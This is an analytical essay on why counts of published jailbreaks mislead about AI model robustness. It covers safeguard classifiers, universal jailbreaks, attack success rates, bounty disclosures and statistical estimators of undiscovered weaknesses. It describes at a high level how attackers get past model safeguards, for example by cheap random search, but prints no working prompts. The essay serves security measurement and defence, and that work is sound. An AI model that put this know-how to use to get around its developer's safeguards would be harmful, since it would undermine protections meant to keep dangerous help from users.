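# Attacker attention bias in the public record of AI model vulnerabilities

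## What the public record of jailbreaks contains

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. People have looked for jailbreaks of chatbots since 2022, and many of them publish what they find. A model's public record is everything openly documented about its jailbreaks, in papers, posts, catalogues, disclosed bounty reports, evaluations and news. A model can appear often in this record because it is easy to break or because many people tried to break it and wrote up their successes, so the number of published jailbreaks does not reliably show which models are weaker. Attention bias is the error of mistaking a difference in attention, meaning the search effort that attackers and researchers put into each model, for a difference in how hard the models are to break.

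### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Developers safeguard against harmful output by training models to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers (smaller AI systems that flag suspect text) on the model's inputs and outputs. Some set these classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer, so a jailbreak may unlock only requests within that buffer. For this reason *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about the Claude model it released in June 2026, distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only borderline material, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

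A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. Testers set different thresholds for "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, defines the standard in words, as a method that reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. A method that works on 70% of requests fails FAR.AI's test but might pass the institute's.

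Much of the vocabulary used for jailbreaks comes from software security, but jailbreaks don't closely resemble typical software bugs. A typical bug is in a specific place in the code, behaves the same way under the same conditions, gets a number in a public list, and goes away when a programmer corrects the code.

A model's replies vary from run to run, so a jailbreak prompt that succeeds once can fail on the next try. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, that an attack can look highly effective by its success rate and still fail to reproduce consistently.

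There is also no settled rule for when two prompts count as the same jailbreak. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in a machine-learning model are often harder to identify precisely than flaws in ordinary software, because the model is shaped by training data rather than a programmer's logic. They can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Timm and colleagues started from 67 elementary techniques and found that these combine into more than a hundred million valid variants. People counting jailbreaks can disagree about whether a working variant is new or a rewording of an old one.

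Repairs can also be partial. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, because developers patch the exact text once it circulates, so they rebuilt the underlying mechanisms in new wording. Developers cannot patch open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without the developer hosting them. An old entry about a hosted model may therefore describe a vulnerability that the developer has since fixed, while an old entry about an open-weight model is probably still accurate.

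### Success rates and judges

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. It depends on which requests the tester chose, how many tries each request got, and who decided what counted as success.

A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model, decides whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded. In Xu and colleagues' notation, an attacker turns a harmful request P into a disguised version T(P), the model M answers it, and the attempt succeeds if Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true. The judge therefore compares the answer with the original request and is not shown the disguised version.

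Some automated judges overcount jailbreaks and others undercount them. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. Agreement ranged from 56% for a rule that matched strings of text to about 91% for a large language model. The string-matching rule counted 64% of the responses that were not jailbreaks as jailbreaks, so early success rates based on it are probably far too high. FAR.AI's 2026 judge counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so its counts are likely too low for models that are often jailbroken.

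### Robustness as effort

From here on, "robustness" means how much effort a stated kind of attacker needs to get a stated kind of harmful help from a model. Security engineers have long rated systems by their "work factor", the computation an attacker needs to break them, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies this idea to language models by comparing attacks at equal spending. "Model A is more robust than model B" is then a testable claim that attackers of the same kind, seeking the same kind of help and held to the same standard of success, need more hours, attempts, money or computation against A than against B.

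The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak of the earlier system and over seven hours for the later one, roughly forty times as long. However, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness against the earlier system, while the later one required a new method. The ten minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent discovering that weakness. Heavy attention to a model can thus make it easier for the next attacker to break, at least until the developer patches the publicly known weaknesses.

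Timm and colleagues measured the cost of finding universal jailbreaks by random search. In July 2026, each one cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a lower bound on the cost for those models. These figures apply to an attacker who sends fixed prompts and never adapts them to the model's replies. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at that scale.

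A model's robustness depends as much on the type of harm tested as on the attacker. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in the biological domain for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found a comparable or larger number for Grok 4.5.

### The channels, and what one entry means in each

In an academic paper, an entry is typically a method. Xu and colleagues list more than thirty, published from 2023 to 2025, and each can produce many prompts and apply to several models. The reported success rate may describe an unusually good version of the method. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring this by subtracting the average success rate over all variants from that of the best variant, then dividing by the best. If the best wording of an attack worked on 80% of requests and the average wording on 20%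 (invented figures), the measure would be 0.75 on a scale from 0 to nearly 1, and the published 80% would be a poor guide to the attack in general. Published results are also often hard to check. Chao and colleagues complained in 2024 that many researchers withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or tested against commercial models that kept changing.

An entry on a forum or social media may be just a prompt or a screenshot. In effect, the poster is claiming that the jailbreak worked for them at least once. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that many jailbreaks go straight to social media. Such posts are easy to lose, and Chao and colleagues noted that crowd-sourced collections of jailbreak prompts had already gone offline.

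Bug bounties are programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws under set rules. They produce more formal entries, each a finding that someone submitted and the organiser accepted. Developers grade these submissions themselves, often by criteria they do not publish, a practice Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, and both are campaigning for a different system. An accepted report enters the public record only if someone discloses it.

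Vendor catalogues collect reports across developers. The best-documented example is 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI that Mozilla runs alongside a security scanning and threat data business. Each entry gives a severity rating, the kind of boundary the attack crossed, the models affected and a top score. Severity and score measure different things. All ten entries on 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page are rated "Low", but six have a top score of 100. Of the 31 disclosures in the site's index, 29 are labelled "Multiple Model". Each of these reports adds to several models' tallies, and its list of affected models will probably omit any model the reporter never tried, even if the attack works on it.

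A system card is the document in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. The results are measured on the developer's own terms, as are similar figures in release announcements. OpenAI, for instance, reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. These results are useful evidence of progress within one company, but they don't support comparisons with another company's models.

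Government and non-profit evaluations come closest to recording effort, but not all of them name the model. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, but its trends report keeps the systems anonymous, so those findings can't be added to any model's record. The institute did name OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a separate evaluation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The size of a model's record also depends heavily on the counting rule. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 by random search and 385 with expert guidance, which would add 448 entries to that model's record if variants are counted but only one if studies are counted.

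News coverage records events and claims, including disputed ones. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported both the announcement and Anthropic's reply that it was not a real jailbreak. A count of headlines would include this case whether or not the jailbreak was real.

These entries can't be merged into one list that counts each jailbreak once per model. A researcher who posts a finding, reports it to a catalogue and later includes it in a paper creates three entries. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields and used categories that could not be matched across systems. Most forms include a field for the model's name but have no standard field for its version or for whether the reporter used the website or the programming interface.

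### What leaves no trace

The public record almost never includes failed attempts or the hours spent on them. The Fable 5 system card is a rare exception. According to SC Media, it reports a public bounty in which outsiders made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, only two jailbreaks that worked on specific, fairly simple tasks. Most of the record lists successes without the hours spent, so readers can't tell whether two jailbreaks took 1,000 hours to find or one afternoon.

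A large share of successful attempts stays private. 0DIN shows 92 reports to the public and reserves another 767, about 89% of the total, for paying customers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak of its model in October 2025 and received only an automated response. The case is public only because he later wrote about it.

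FAR.AI's test covered seven models from four companies, a sensible choice for a group worried about the most capable systems, but it has no results for any other model. A missing result is hard to interpret, because the model may have withstood thousands of attempts that nobody wrote up or may never have been attacked.

If a hypothetical famous model has thirty published jailbreaks and an obscure one has nine, the famous model could be easier to break than the obscure one, just as hard, or much harder. Comparing their robustness would require knowing how many hours attackers spent on each, how skilled they were, what harmful help they sought, and how many of the thirty jailbreaks are rewordings of one another. Published entries rarely include any of this information.

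## How attention turns into a record

A vulnerability enters the public record only after someone chooses a model to attack, finds a way past its safeguards and tells others about it, and a journal, forum, catalogue or developer publishes the report. Anyone keeping a tally then adds one to that model's total. The model's robustness mainly affects how long it takes to find a way past the safeguards. The other steps depend on what attackers want, whom they tell and what publishers find interesting, and any of these can change the tally as much as robustness does.

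### A formula for the expected number of entries

A simple formula makes the size of these effects easier to see. It is an illustration, and its figures are fictitious.

Suppose a model has K distinct weaknesses, each of which would give whoever found it one jailbreak. Attackers search for E hours in total, and in any hour they have a small chance λ of finding each weakness. The chance that they have missed a particular weakness after E hours is e^(−λE), so on average they will have found K(1 − e^(−λE)) of them. If each discovery has a chance p of reaching the public record, the expected number of entries is

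R = pK(1 − e^(−λE)).

In a hypothetical comparison, an obscure Model B has more than twice as many weaknesses as a famous Model A, but attackers spend fifteen times as long on A and publish a larger share of what they find in it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses (K) | 40 | 100 |
| Chance per hour of finding each (λ) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hours of search (E) | 3,000 | 200 |
| Weaknesses found | 38 | 18 |
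| Chance of publication (p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected entries (R) | 30 | 9 |
| Entries per 1,000 hours | 10 | 45 |
| Average hours to a newcomer's first jailbreak, 1/(Kλ) | 25 | 10 |

The bottom row shows robustness, measured as the time an attacker starting from scratch needs to break the model. A takes 2.5 times as long to break as B, yet it has more than three times as many entries.

Dividing entries by hours ranks the two models correctly but overcorrects, making B look 4.5 times worse than A when it has only 2.5 times as many weaknesses. The cause is saturation. A's attackers find about 25 weaknesses in their first 1,000 hours and only three or four in their last 1,000, because few are left to find. Those last hours lower A's average, while B's attackers stopped when they were still finding weaknesses quickly.

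The difference in publication rates shifts the result in the opposite direction. If finders had published the same share of their discoveries for both models, B would have looked about seven times worse in the hourly comparison. The figure of 4.5 comes from two errors that partly cancel, and with other values of p they could just as easily have compounded.

The right correction depends on how far the search has gone. Early on, when λE is small, R is roughly pKλE. Entries then rise in proportion to hours, so dividing entries by hours gives a fair comparison if publication rates are similar. Once attackers have found nearly everything, R is close to pK and the number of hours hardly affects it. Doubling the search on A to 6,000 hours would add one or two entries, while doubling it on B to 400 hours would add about seven.

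R alone is not enough to work out how many weaknesses a model has. Model A, with 40 weaknesses, has 30 entries after 3,000 hours of search. A model with 400 weaknesses would also have 30 entries after 100 hours, at the same publication rate. So would a model with 80 weaknesses after 3,000 hours, if finders published 40% of their discoveries instead of 80%.

The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that every weakness is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that ten of A's forty weaknesses are easy (λ = 0.01) and thirty are hard (λ = 0.0001). After 3,000 hours, attackers would have found all ten easy ones and about eight of the hard ones, and new discoveries would come roughly once every 450 hours. The search would look finished even though more than half the weaknesses were still undiscovered.

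The value of λ depends on the attacker as well as the model. Organisers of open competitions can adjust for attackers' skill, and testers who give every model the same budget can report a cost per jailbreak. Forum posts rarely include a skill adjustment or a cost.

### How attackers choose targets

The formula takes E as given, but attackers decide where to spend their hours. The same problem arose earlier with malware, when for years Windows had a great deal of it and Apple's Macs had very little. This could have meant that Macs were harder to attack or that few attackers tried. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008), a three-page article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, used game theory to predict when attackers would turn to Macs.

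An April 2012 press article carried by MacSurfer sets out O'Donnell's calculation. Let f be the share of computers that aren't Macs and v the value to a criminal of infecting one machine. O'Donnell assumed that every non-Mac user ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware, and that no Mac user ran any. Attacking other computers then yields (1 − 0.8)fv, and attacking Macs yields (1 − f)v. The two are equal when f = 5/6, so Macs become the better target once they make up about a sixth of all computers. Below that share, a criminal who wants the most infections ignores Macs, even though every attack on one would succeed.

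Attackers can still prefer the more widely used system when it is much more secure. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) describes an example from O'Donnell in which Windows has 85% of the market, the Mac has 4%, and the Mac resists 80% of attacks. Criminals still do best by attacking only Windows, unless Windows resists more than 99% of attacks. Windows could therefore be about twenty times harder to infect per attempt and still account for all the malware.

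The prediction had a mixed outcome. In 2012 malware called Flashback infected 700,000 Macs, even though the Mac's market share was about 11%, still below the threshold. According to MacSurfer's article, O'Donnell explained that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed, which made Windows less attractive to attackers. With a detection rate of 93% the threshold falls to 6.5%, a share that Apple had passed years earlier. That change makes the model fit the outbreak, but it also shows how much the threshold depends on the detection rate. The 93% came from a test on a fixed set of 300,000 samples, which may not be a good guide to how often antivirus software catches new malware. O'Donnell also conceded that he had left out the effort of learning to attack a new system and had treated every computer as equally valuable.

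The general idea is better supported than the exact threshold. Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation*, an article from the security company Kaspersky, argues that Mac malware arrived late, but probably not because the system was especially hardened or because ways to attack it were unavailable. Its evidence is the "Month of Apple Bugs", a 2007 project that showed flaws in Apple's code well before criminals took much interest. For several years, then, a count of Mac malware mostly measured attackers' attention to Macs.

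People who write malware make money from other people's computers, so they can earn more by attacking software with more users. Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot needs only one model that will give it, however few other people use that model. Popularity matters more to people who want readers, citations or a bounty for their jailbreak. O'Donnell's logic therefore applies better to those who write the public record than to those who would misuse a model. A popular model could have a long record while the people developers worry about most are quietly using a different one.

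O'Donnell also took market share as fixed. In Arce's 2016 model, users choose between two platforms and prefer the one that is both popular and safe. The ratio of the platforms' market shares settles at the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so a platform that is a quarter as vulnerable as its rival ends up with twice as many users. If so, the popular platform would be the safer one, and a count of attacks would tend to mislead. But the rule fits Arce's own figures poorly. He gives Windows 91% of the PC market and the Mac 7.5%, which under the rule would make Windows almost 150 times less vulnerable than the Mac. Price, habit and available software surely explain most of the gap in market share. For chatbots too, it would be unsafe to infer much about robustness from popularity, in either direction.

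### Feedbacks that can reverse the bias

Attention can change a model as well as make it look worse than it is. A model's reputation can also affect who attacks it.

Patching is the most direct case. Suppose the developers of A and B fix every published weakness. A is left with about ten, most of which attackers found and kept to themselves, while B still has 91. A newcomer now needs roughly 100 hours to break A and 11 to break B, so A has gone from 2.5 times as hard to break as B to about nine times as hard. A's thirty old entries remain in the record even though the weaknesses they describe have been fixed. This assumes that the patches block the underlying methods, not just the published wording, and that no update creates new weaknesses.

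When attackers favor soft targets, the tally can rank the models correctly but exaggerate the gap between them. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help them. If attackers learn that B is easy, B might get the 3,000 hours while A gets 200. With a publication rate of 0.8 for both models, B would have about 76 entries and A about six. That is about 13 times as many entries for B, which has only 2.5 times as many weaknesses.

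However, people who want a model's help for something harmful have little reason to publish, and they can stop at their first success. If ten such attackers worked on each model, there would be ten successes on each, after about 250 hours in total on A and 100 on B. The difference in robustness would appear only in the hours, which nobody would record.

Prestige can pull attention toward the hardest targets. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) observed that the Mac's reputation for security meant greater bragging rights for anyone who broke it. Researchers at the annual Pwn2Own hacking contest demonstrated previously unknown Mac flaws in 2009, 2010 and 2011, and won large cash prizes. Criminals largely left the Mac alone in those years, so it would have looked much less secure judged by contest results than by malware counts. A chatbot whose developer advertises strong safeguards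 probably attracts people seeking prestige, as the Mac did at Pwn2Own. A successful attack on it is also more newsworthy, which raises p as well as E.

Better security can even attract more attackers by making a platform more popular. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) extends Arce's earlier work by letting platforms choose how strongly to defend themselves. Stronger defence deters attackers directly, but it also draws in users, and a larger user base lets attackers operate at greater scale. Under some conditions the second effect is larger, and extra defence increases the incentive to attack. The argument is purely theoretical, and it applies to chatbots only to the extent that attackers care how many people use a model.

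A model with a long record can still be highly robust if patching and prestige lengthened it, but a long record is a sign of weakness if attackers were rushing toward soft targets. No standard correction therefore works for every record, and anyone using a tally needs to know which of these feedbacks dominated and for how long.

### Data that would separate weakness from attention

The missing quantities are measurable in principle. Someone would need the hours spent searching (including unsuccessful ones), the share of discoveries that become public, and some sign of how close the search is to finding no new vulnerabilities.

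Developers who run their own programmes can estimate the hours participants spent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper about an Anthropic defence against universal jailbreaks, describes a bounty that drew 113 reports. The researchers divided time into blocks, counted the blocks in which a participant was active, and multiplied by the length of a block. They chose the block length that gave the closest match to the hours participants reported in a survey, and cautioned that people may overstate how long they worked. Outsiders could not repeat this estimate because only the developer has the logs.

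*The Undiscovered* (2015), a column by the security researcher Dan Geer, borrows two methods from wildlife biology to estimate how many weaknesses remain. In one, removal-capture, a biologist catches frogs in a pond for a fixed time, takes them away, and then hunts again for the same length of time. If the second catch is much smaller, the first must have taken a large share of the frogs. With catches of n₁ and n₂, the estimated starting population is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂).

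This works for the illustrative models because the discovery formula also assumes that equal effort finds an equal fraction of the remaining weaknesses. A's attackers find 31 weaknesses in their first 1,500 hours and 7 in the next 1,500, and 31²/(31 − 7) gives 40, which is correct. B's attackers find 18 in the first 200 hours and 15 in the next 200, which gives 108, close to the true 100. But small chance differences in the second batch would change B's estimate a lot. Finding 17 would give 324, and finding 13 would give 65. Removal-capture is least reliable for lightly searched models, whose counts most need correcting.

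Capture-recapture uses overlap instead. The biologist marks the first catch, releases it, and counts how many of the second catch have marks. For jailbreaks, the two catches could be the weaknesses that two teams find by searching the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 30, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the first team found about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 30/0.6, or 50. The teams found 38 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about 12 that neither has found. The general formula for the estimated total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number they share.

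For small samples, Geer recommends the variant (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 49 here. The uncertainty is large with either formula. The usual formula for the standard error gives about 6, so even if every assumption holds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 38, the number already seen, to about 60.

### Estimating what nobody has found from what people found once

Ecologists have a related problem when they count the species in a forest, because they never see all of them. Species that turn up only once in a large sample suggest that others have not turned up at all. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is like an individual animal, and each distinct program behaviour like a species.

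Two estimators do most of the work. The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs so far. The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of species as

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Many singletons and few doubletons mean that a lot is still hidden.

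Böhme tried this on an image-processing library. After 12 hours the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the program, 447 of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later the estimate was below 1 in a million, and Böhme suggests that a tester could reasonably stop there.

The estimates of the total were less steady. Applying Chao1 to Böhme's figures gives about 6,370 paths from the first 12 hours of data and about 5,200 from the first 24. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total. The two estimates differ from that count by 18% and 4%, which is still respectable for a method that needs only a few counts.

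A sudden change in the search is harder to handle. Ten minutes into the same test, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements, and extrapolation predicted that it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%, because this fuzzer builds on inputs that worked earlier and had found a way into code it had not reached before. People who look for jailbreaks behave in much the same way. One new idea can lead to dozens of variants that nobody could have predicted by counting earlier singletons.

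To use these estimators on a chatbot, testers would have to log repeated discoveries. If 200 successful attempts at a model yielded 38 distinct jailbreaks, ten of them seen once and five seen twice, Chao1 would give a total of about 48, and about one in twenty further successes would be new. The public record seldom allows this calculation. Papers and catalogues mostly cover new methods, so each jailbreak tends to appear once and later rediscoveries go unrecorded. Chao1 divides by the number of jailbreaks seen twice, which is zero in a record where every jailbreak appears only once.

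### Where the estimates go wrong

Capture-recapture assumes that the two teams search independently, which is doubtful when both have read the same forum posts. Suppose a model has 50 weaknesses, 10 of which are public. Both teams try the public ones first and succeed with all 10. Of the other 40, one team finds 20 and the other finds 10, with 5 in common. The teams' lists then contain 30 and 20 weaknesses, with 15 shared, so the estimated total is 40 (30 × 20 ÷ 15) instead of 50, and the search looks more complete than it is.

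Excluding the public attacks corrects the estimate in this example. The private discoveries give 20 × 10/5 = 40, and adding back the ten public attacks gives the correct total of 50. Geer takes similar advice from a 1993 simulation study of software design reviews, which recommended grouping faults that are about equally easy to find and estimating each group separately. This correction requires knowing which discoveries came from public sources, and attackers don't always remember where an idea came from.

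Unequal difficulty lowers the estimate even if the teams don't copy each other. Both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones, so their lists overlap heavily. Other departures from the assumptions raise the estimate. If the teams divide the work to avoid duplication and share only four discoveries, the original lists of 30 and 20 give an estimate of 150. If the developer patches all of the first team's discoveries before the second team starts, the lists won't overlap and the method can't produce an estimate.

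*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much dependence between sources can distort an estimate. Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate the number of actions AI agents took from several incomplete logs, while a separate ledger kept the true total. When he combined activity logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs; he had excluded 23 other runs because of technical faults. When he used only two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions. Two teams working from the same list of public attacks have a similar problem, because they miss the same vulnerabilities.

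Theodoro also found that the failures weren't visible in the estimate. In one simulation, raising the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the records couldn't show cut the interval's success rate to 19% but hardly widened the interval. He recommends judging the method by how the data were collected, and including at least one source of a different kind from the rest.

Different kinds of source may be hard to find for jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues' random and expert-guided searches both drew on the same pool of techniques. On the two models they could break, the success rates of the two searches rose and fell together across domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They concluded that the experts had improved attacks on weak points that random search already exposed. Treating the two searches as independent captures would probably produce a large overlap and an estimate that was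 too low.

The estimate is also distorted because there is no settled rule for when two jailbreaks are the same. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links within a computer-checked proof, describes a similar problem in ecology. When ecologists identify animals from DNA samples, a laboratory error can create a "ghost", an animal that doesn't exist and so can't be caught again. Ghosts add to the count of marked animals but never to the overlap, so the estimated population is too high. A reworded jailbreak logged as new inflates the estimate in the same way. If the two teams fail to recognise four of their 12 shared weaknesses as matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 75.

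False successes also add entries for vulnerabilities that don't exist. If one list is complete and correct but a fifth of the entries on the other are answers a judge wrongly accepted, the estimate comes out 25% too high.

Copying and inconsistent matching bias the estimate in opposite directions. Two teams could easily do both, and nobody could tell from the result whether the errors had cancelled. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing because of the same two problems. Testers often can't tell when two crashes have the same cause, and the captures aren't independent. Geer was more hopeful and proposed hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same software. Geer's proposal seems worth trying for jailbreaks if the teams agree beforehand on what counts as one weakness and record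 which ideas they borrowed. Applying the formula to public lists after the fact is much harder to defend.

### Are the flaws few or practically unlimited?

All these estimators assume that there is a total to estimate. Security researchers have argued for years about whether that total is small enough for fixing individual flaws to matter. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Geer pointed out that fixing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. He thought flaws were scarce enough that a government could buy up the world's supply. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones would still help a great deal.

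Spring argues that the supply of flaws is practically unlimited. A general method for labeling every state of any program as safe or unsafe would have to determine how many states the program passes through, and therefore whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine that, so no general method can list every flaw. Real computers are finite, but the number of possible states for a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits, so a tester still couldn't come close to checking them all.

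The argument convincingly shows that nobody can prove in general that a program has no flaws left. It doesn't show that a particular program has many, or that an attacker could find the next one in a reasonable time.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, takes the opposite view. Its April 2026 post, *The zero-days are numbered*, reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped identify. Mozilla's engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They reason that people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could understand it, which limits how strange its flaws can be. The post concludes that "the defects are finite." The 271 fixes are good evidence of a large backlog but weaker evidence that it is nearly gone. Showing that would take a second search of similar strength that found far fewer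 vulnerabilities.

Aggarwal and Singh, two executives at the bug bounty company HackerOne, drew the opposite conclusion from the same wave of AI discoveries. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, they argue that flaws were dense all along and that slow human searching made them look sparse: "The discovery rate sets the perceived density." In their hypothetical example, two human teams find 80 and then 60 flaws, which gives a removal-capture estimate of 320. An AI system finds 800 and then 720 in the same software, which gives 8,000. HackerOne sells help with finding vulnerabilities, but the example does show a limit of the method, which estimates only the flaws that a given kind of search can reach.

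According to the security blog WeLiveSecurity (2026), Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University told the Black Hat conference that his team had found around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with older GPT models. Organising the models' work differently raised the number to about 600, and training on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. The total more than tripled because the search improved. Even a careful estimate made at 300 would have reflected only what the original method could find. The blog post expresses hope that discoveries will soon peak and then decline, but admits that this may be misplaced optimism. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists the number of vulnerabilities, and how easy they are to find, as unknowns.

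For jailbreaks, the size of K depends partly on whether one counts basic techniques or the far more numerous prompts that combine them. If K is enormous and λ is tiny, so that attackers find new jailbreaks at a steady Kλ per hour, the formula reduces to R = pKλE and saturation disappears. Dividing entries by hours is then the right correction, apart from differences in publication. Patching thirty weaknesses makes almost no difference to the next attacker in that case, but it could remove most of the problem if K is a few dozen.

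Spring leaves open the practical question of whether defenders can make finding another flaw take more effort than the flaw is worth to an attacker. Answering it doesn't require knowing K. In the illustration, a newcomer needs 25 hours to break a model whether it has 40 weaknesses with a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of finding each, or 40,000 with a chance of 1 in a million. A tester can measure those hours directly by timing a newcomer.

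## What counts of software flaws have shown

Measuring how long attackers take to break into a system is expensive, so people who compare the security of ordinary software have mostly counted published flaws instead. Their usual source is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, in which authorised organisations, including vendors such as Microsoft and Google, give each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. The US government's National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products.

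The CVE list, which began in 1999, is far more orderly than the public record of jailbreaks. Even so, some of the people who know it best have warned for years against using it to rank products.

### Four biases in flaw databases

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) is a short paper by two flaw database maintainers who were tired of seeing others misuse the data. Steve Christey worked on the CVE list, and Brian Martin on the larger OSVDB. The paper describes four biases that distort the totals before anyone calculates a statistic.

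Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine, which methods they use, and which sources database maintainers monitor. In August 2008 a single researcher with a crude but effective method caused a large spike in reports of symlink flaws, in which a program follows a planted shortcut to a file it shouldn't touch. The spike appeared because one person had started looking for the mistake, though on a graph it would look as if programmers had suddenly started making it. From 2012 a pair of researchers similarly drove up the count for a single product, and that work put them among the most prolific finders of that period.

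Publication bias comes from what finders decide to reveal. One prominent researcher had published many flaws in the software that runs industrial equipment, then started a business and kept new findings private as a competitive advantage. Christey and Martin expected articles to compare the 2012 and 2013 totals for industrial software, probably without mentioning his decision.

Abstraction bias is their term for differences in what counts as one flaw. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives each its own. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) describes a memory problem in version 13 of the Firefox browser that appears as one Mozilla security advisory, three entries in Mozilla's bug tracker and three CVEs. Anyone who compared Firefox's advisories with another browser's CVEs would be comparing different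 units.

Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and scoring a flaw. When a report has few details, analysts often assume the worst and give the flaw the highest severity score. A vendor that explains its flaws badly can therefore appear to have more dangerous ones.

Together these biases can change a total a great deal. The published counts that Dark Reading (2013) collected for all software flaws disclosed in 2012 ranged from 5,281, in a report that used the National Vulnerability Database, to 9,184, in OSVDB. The gap is wider for lists of flaws that attackers are known to have used. *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (Martin, jericho.blog, 2026) compares four such lists in April 2026. The shortest, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had 1,559 entries, and the longest, from the commercial database VulnDB, had 7,014.

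VulnDB's list had 4,123 entries at the start of 2025 and grew by nearly 3,000, or about 70%, over the next fifteen months. Martin is sure that attackers did not begin using that many more flaws in that time, and he attributes the increase to a concerted effort to catalogue past and present cases. A database's count can therefore rise this much mainly because its staff put more work into cataloguing.

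In the earlier discovery formula, selection bias affects the hours spent searching and the chance of finding each weakness, while publication bias affects the share of discoveries that become public. The formula has no term for the other two biases. It assumes that everyone agrees on what a weakness is and recognises one correctly.

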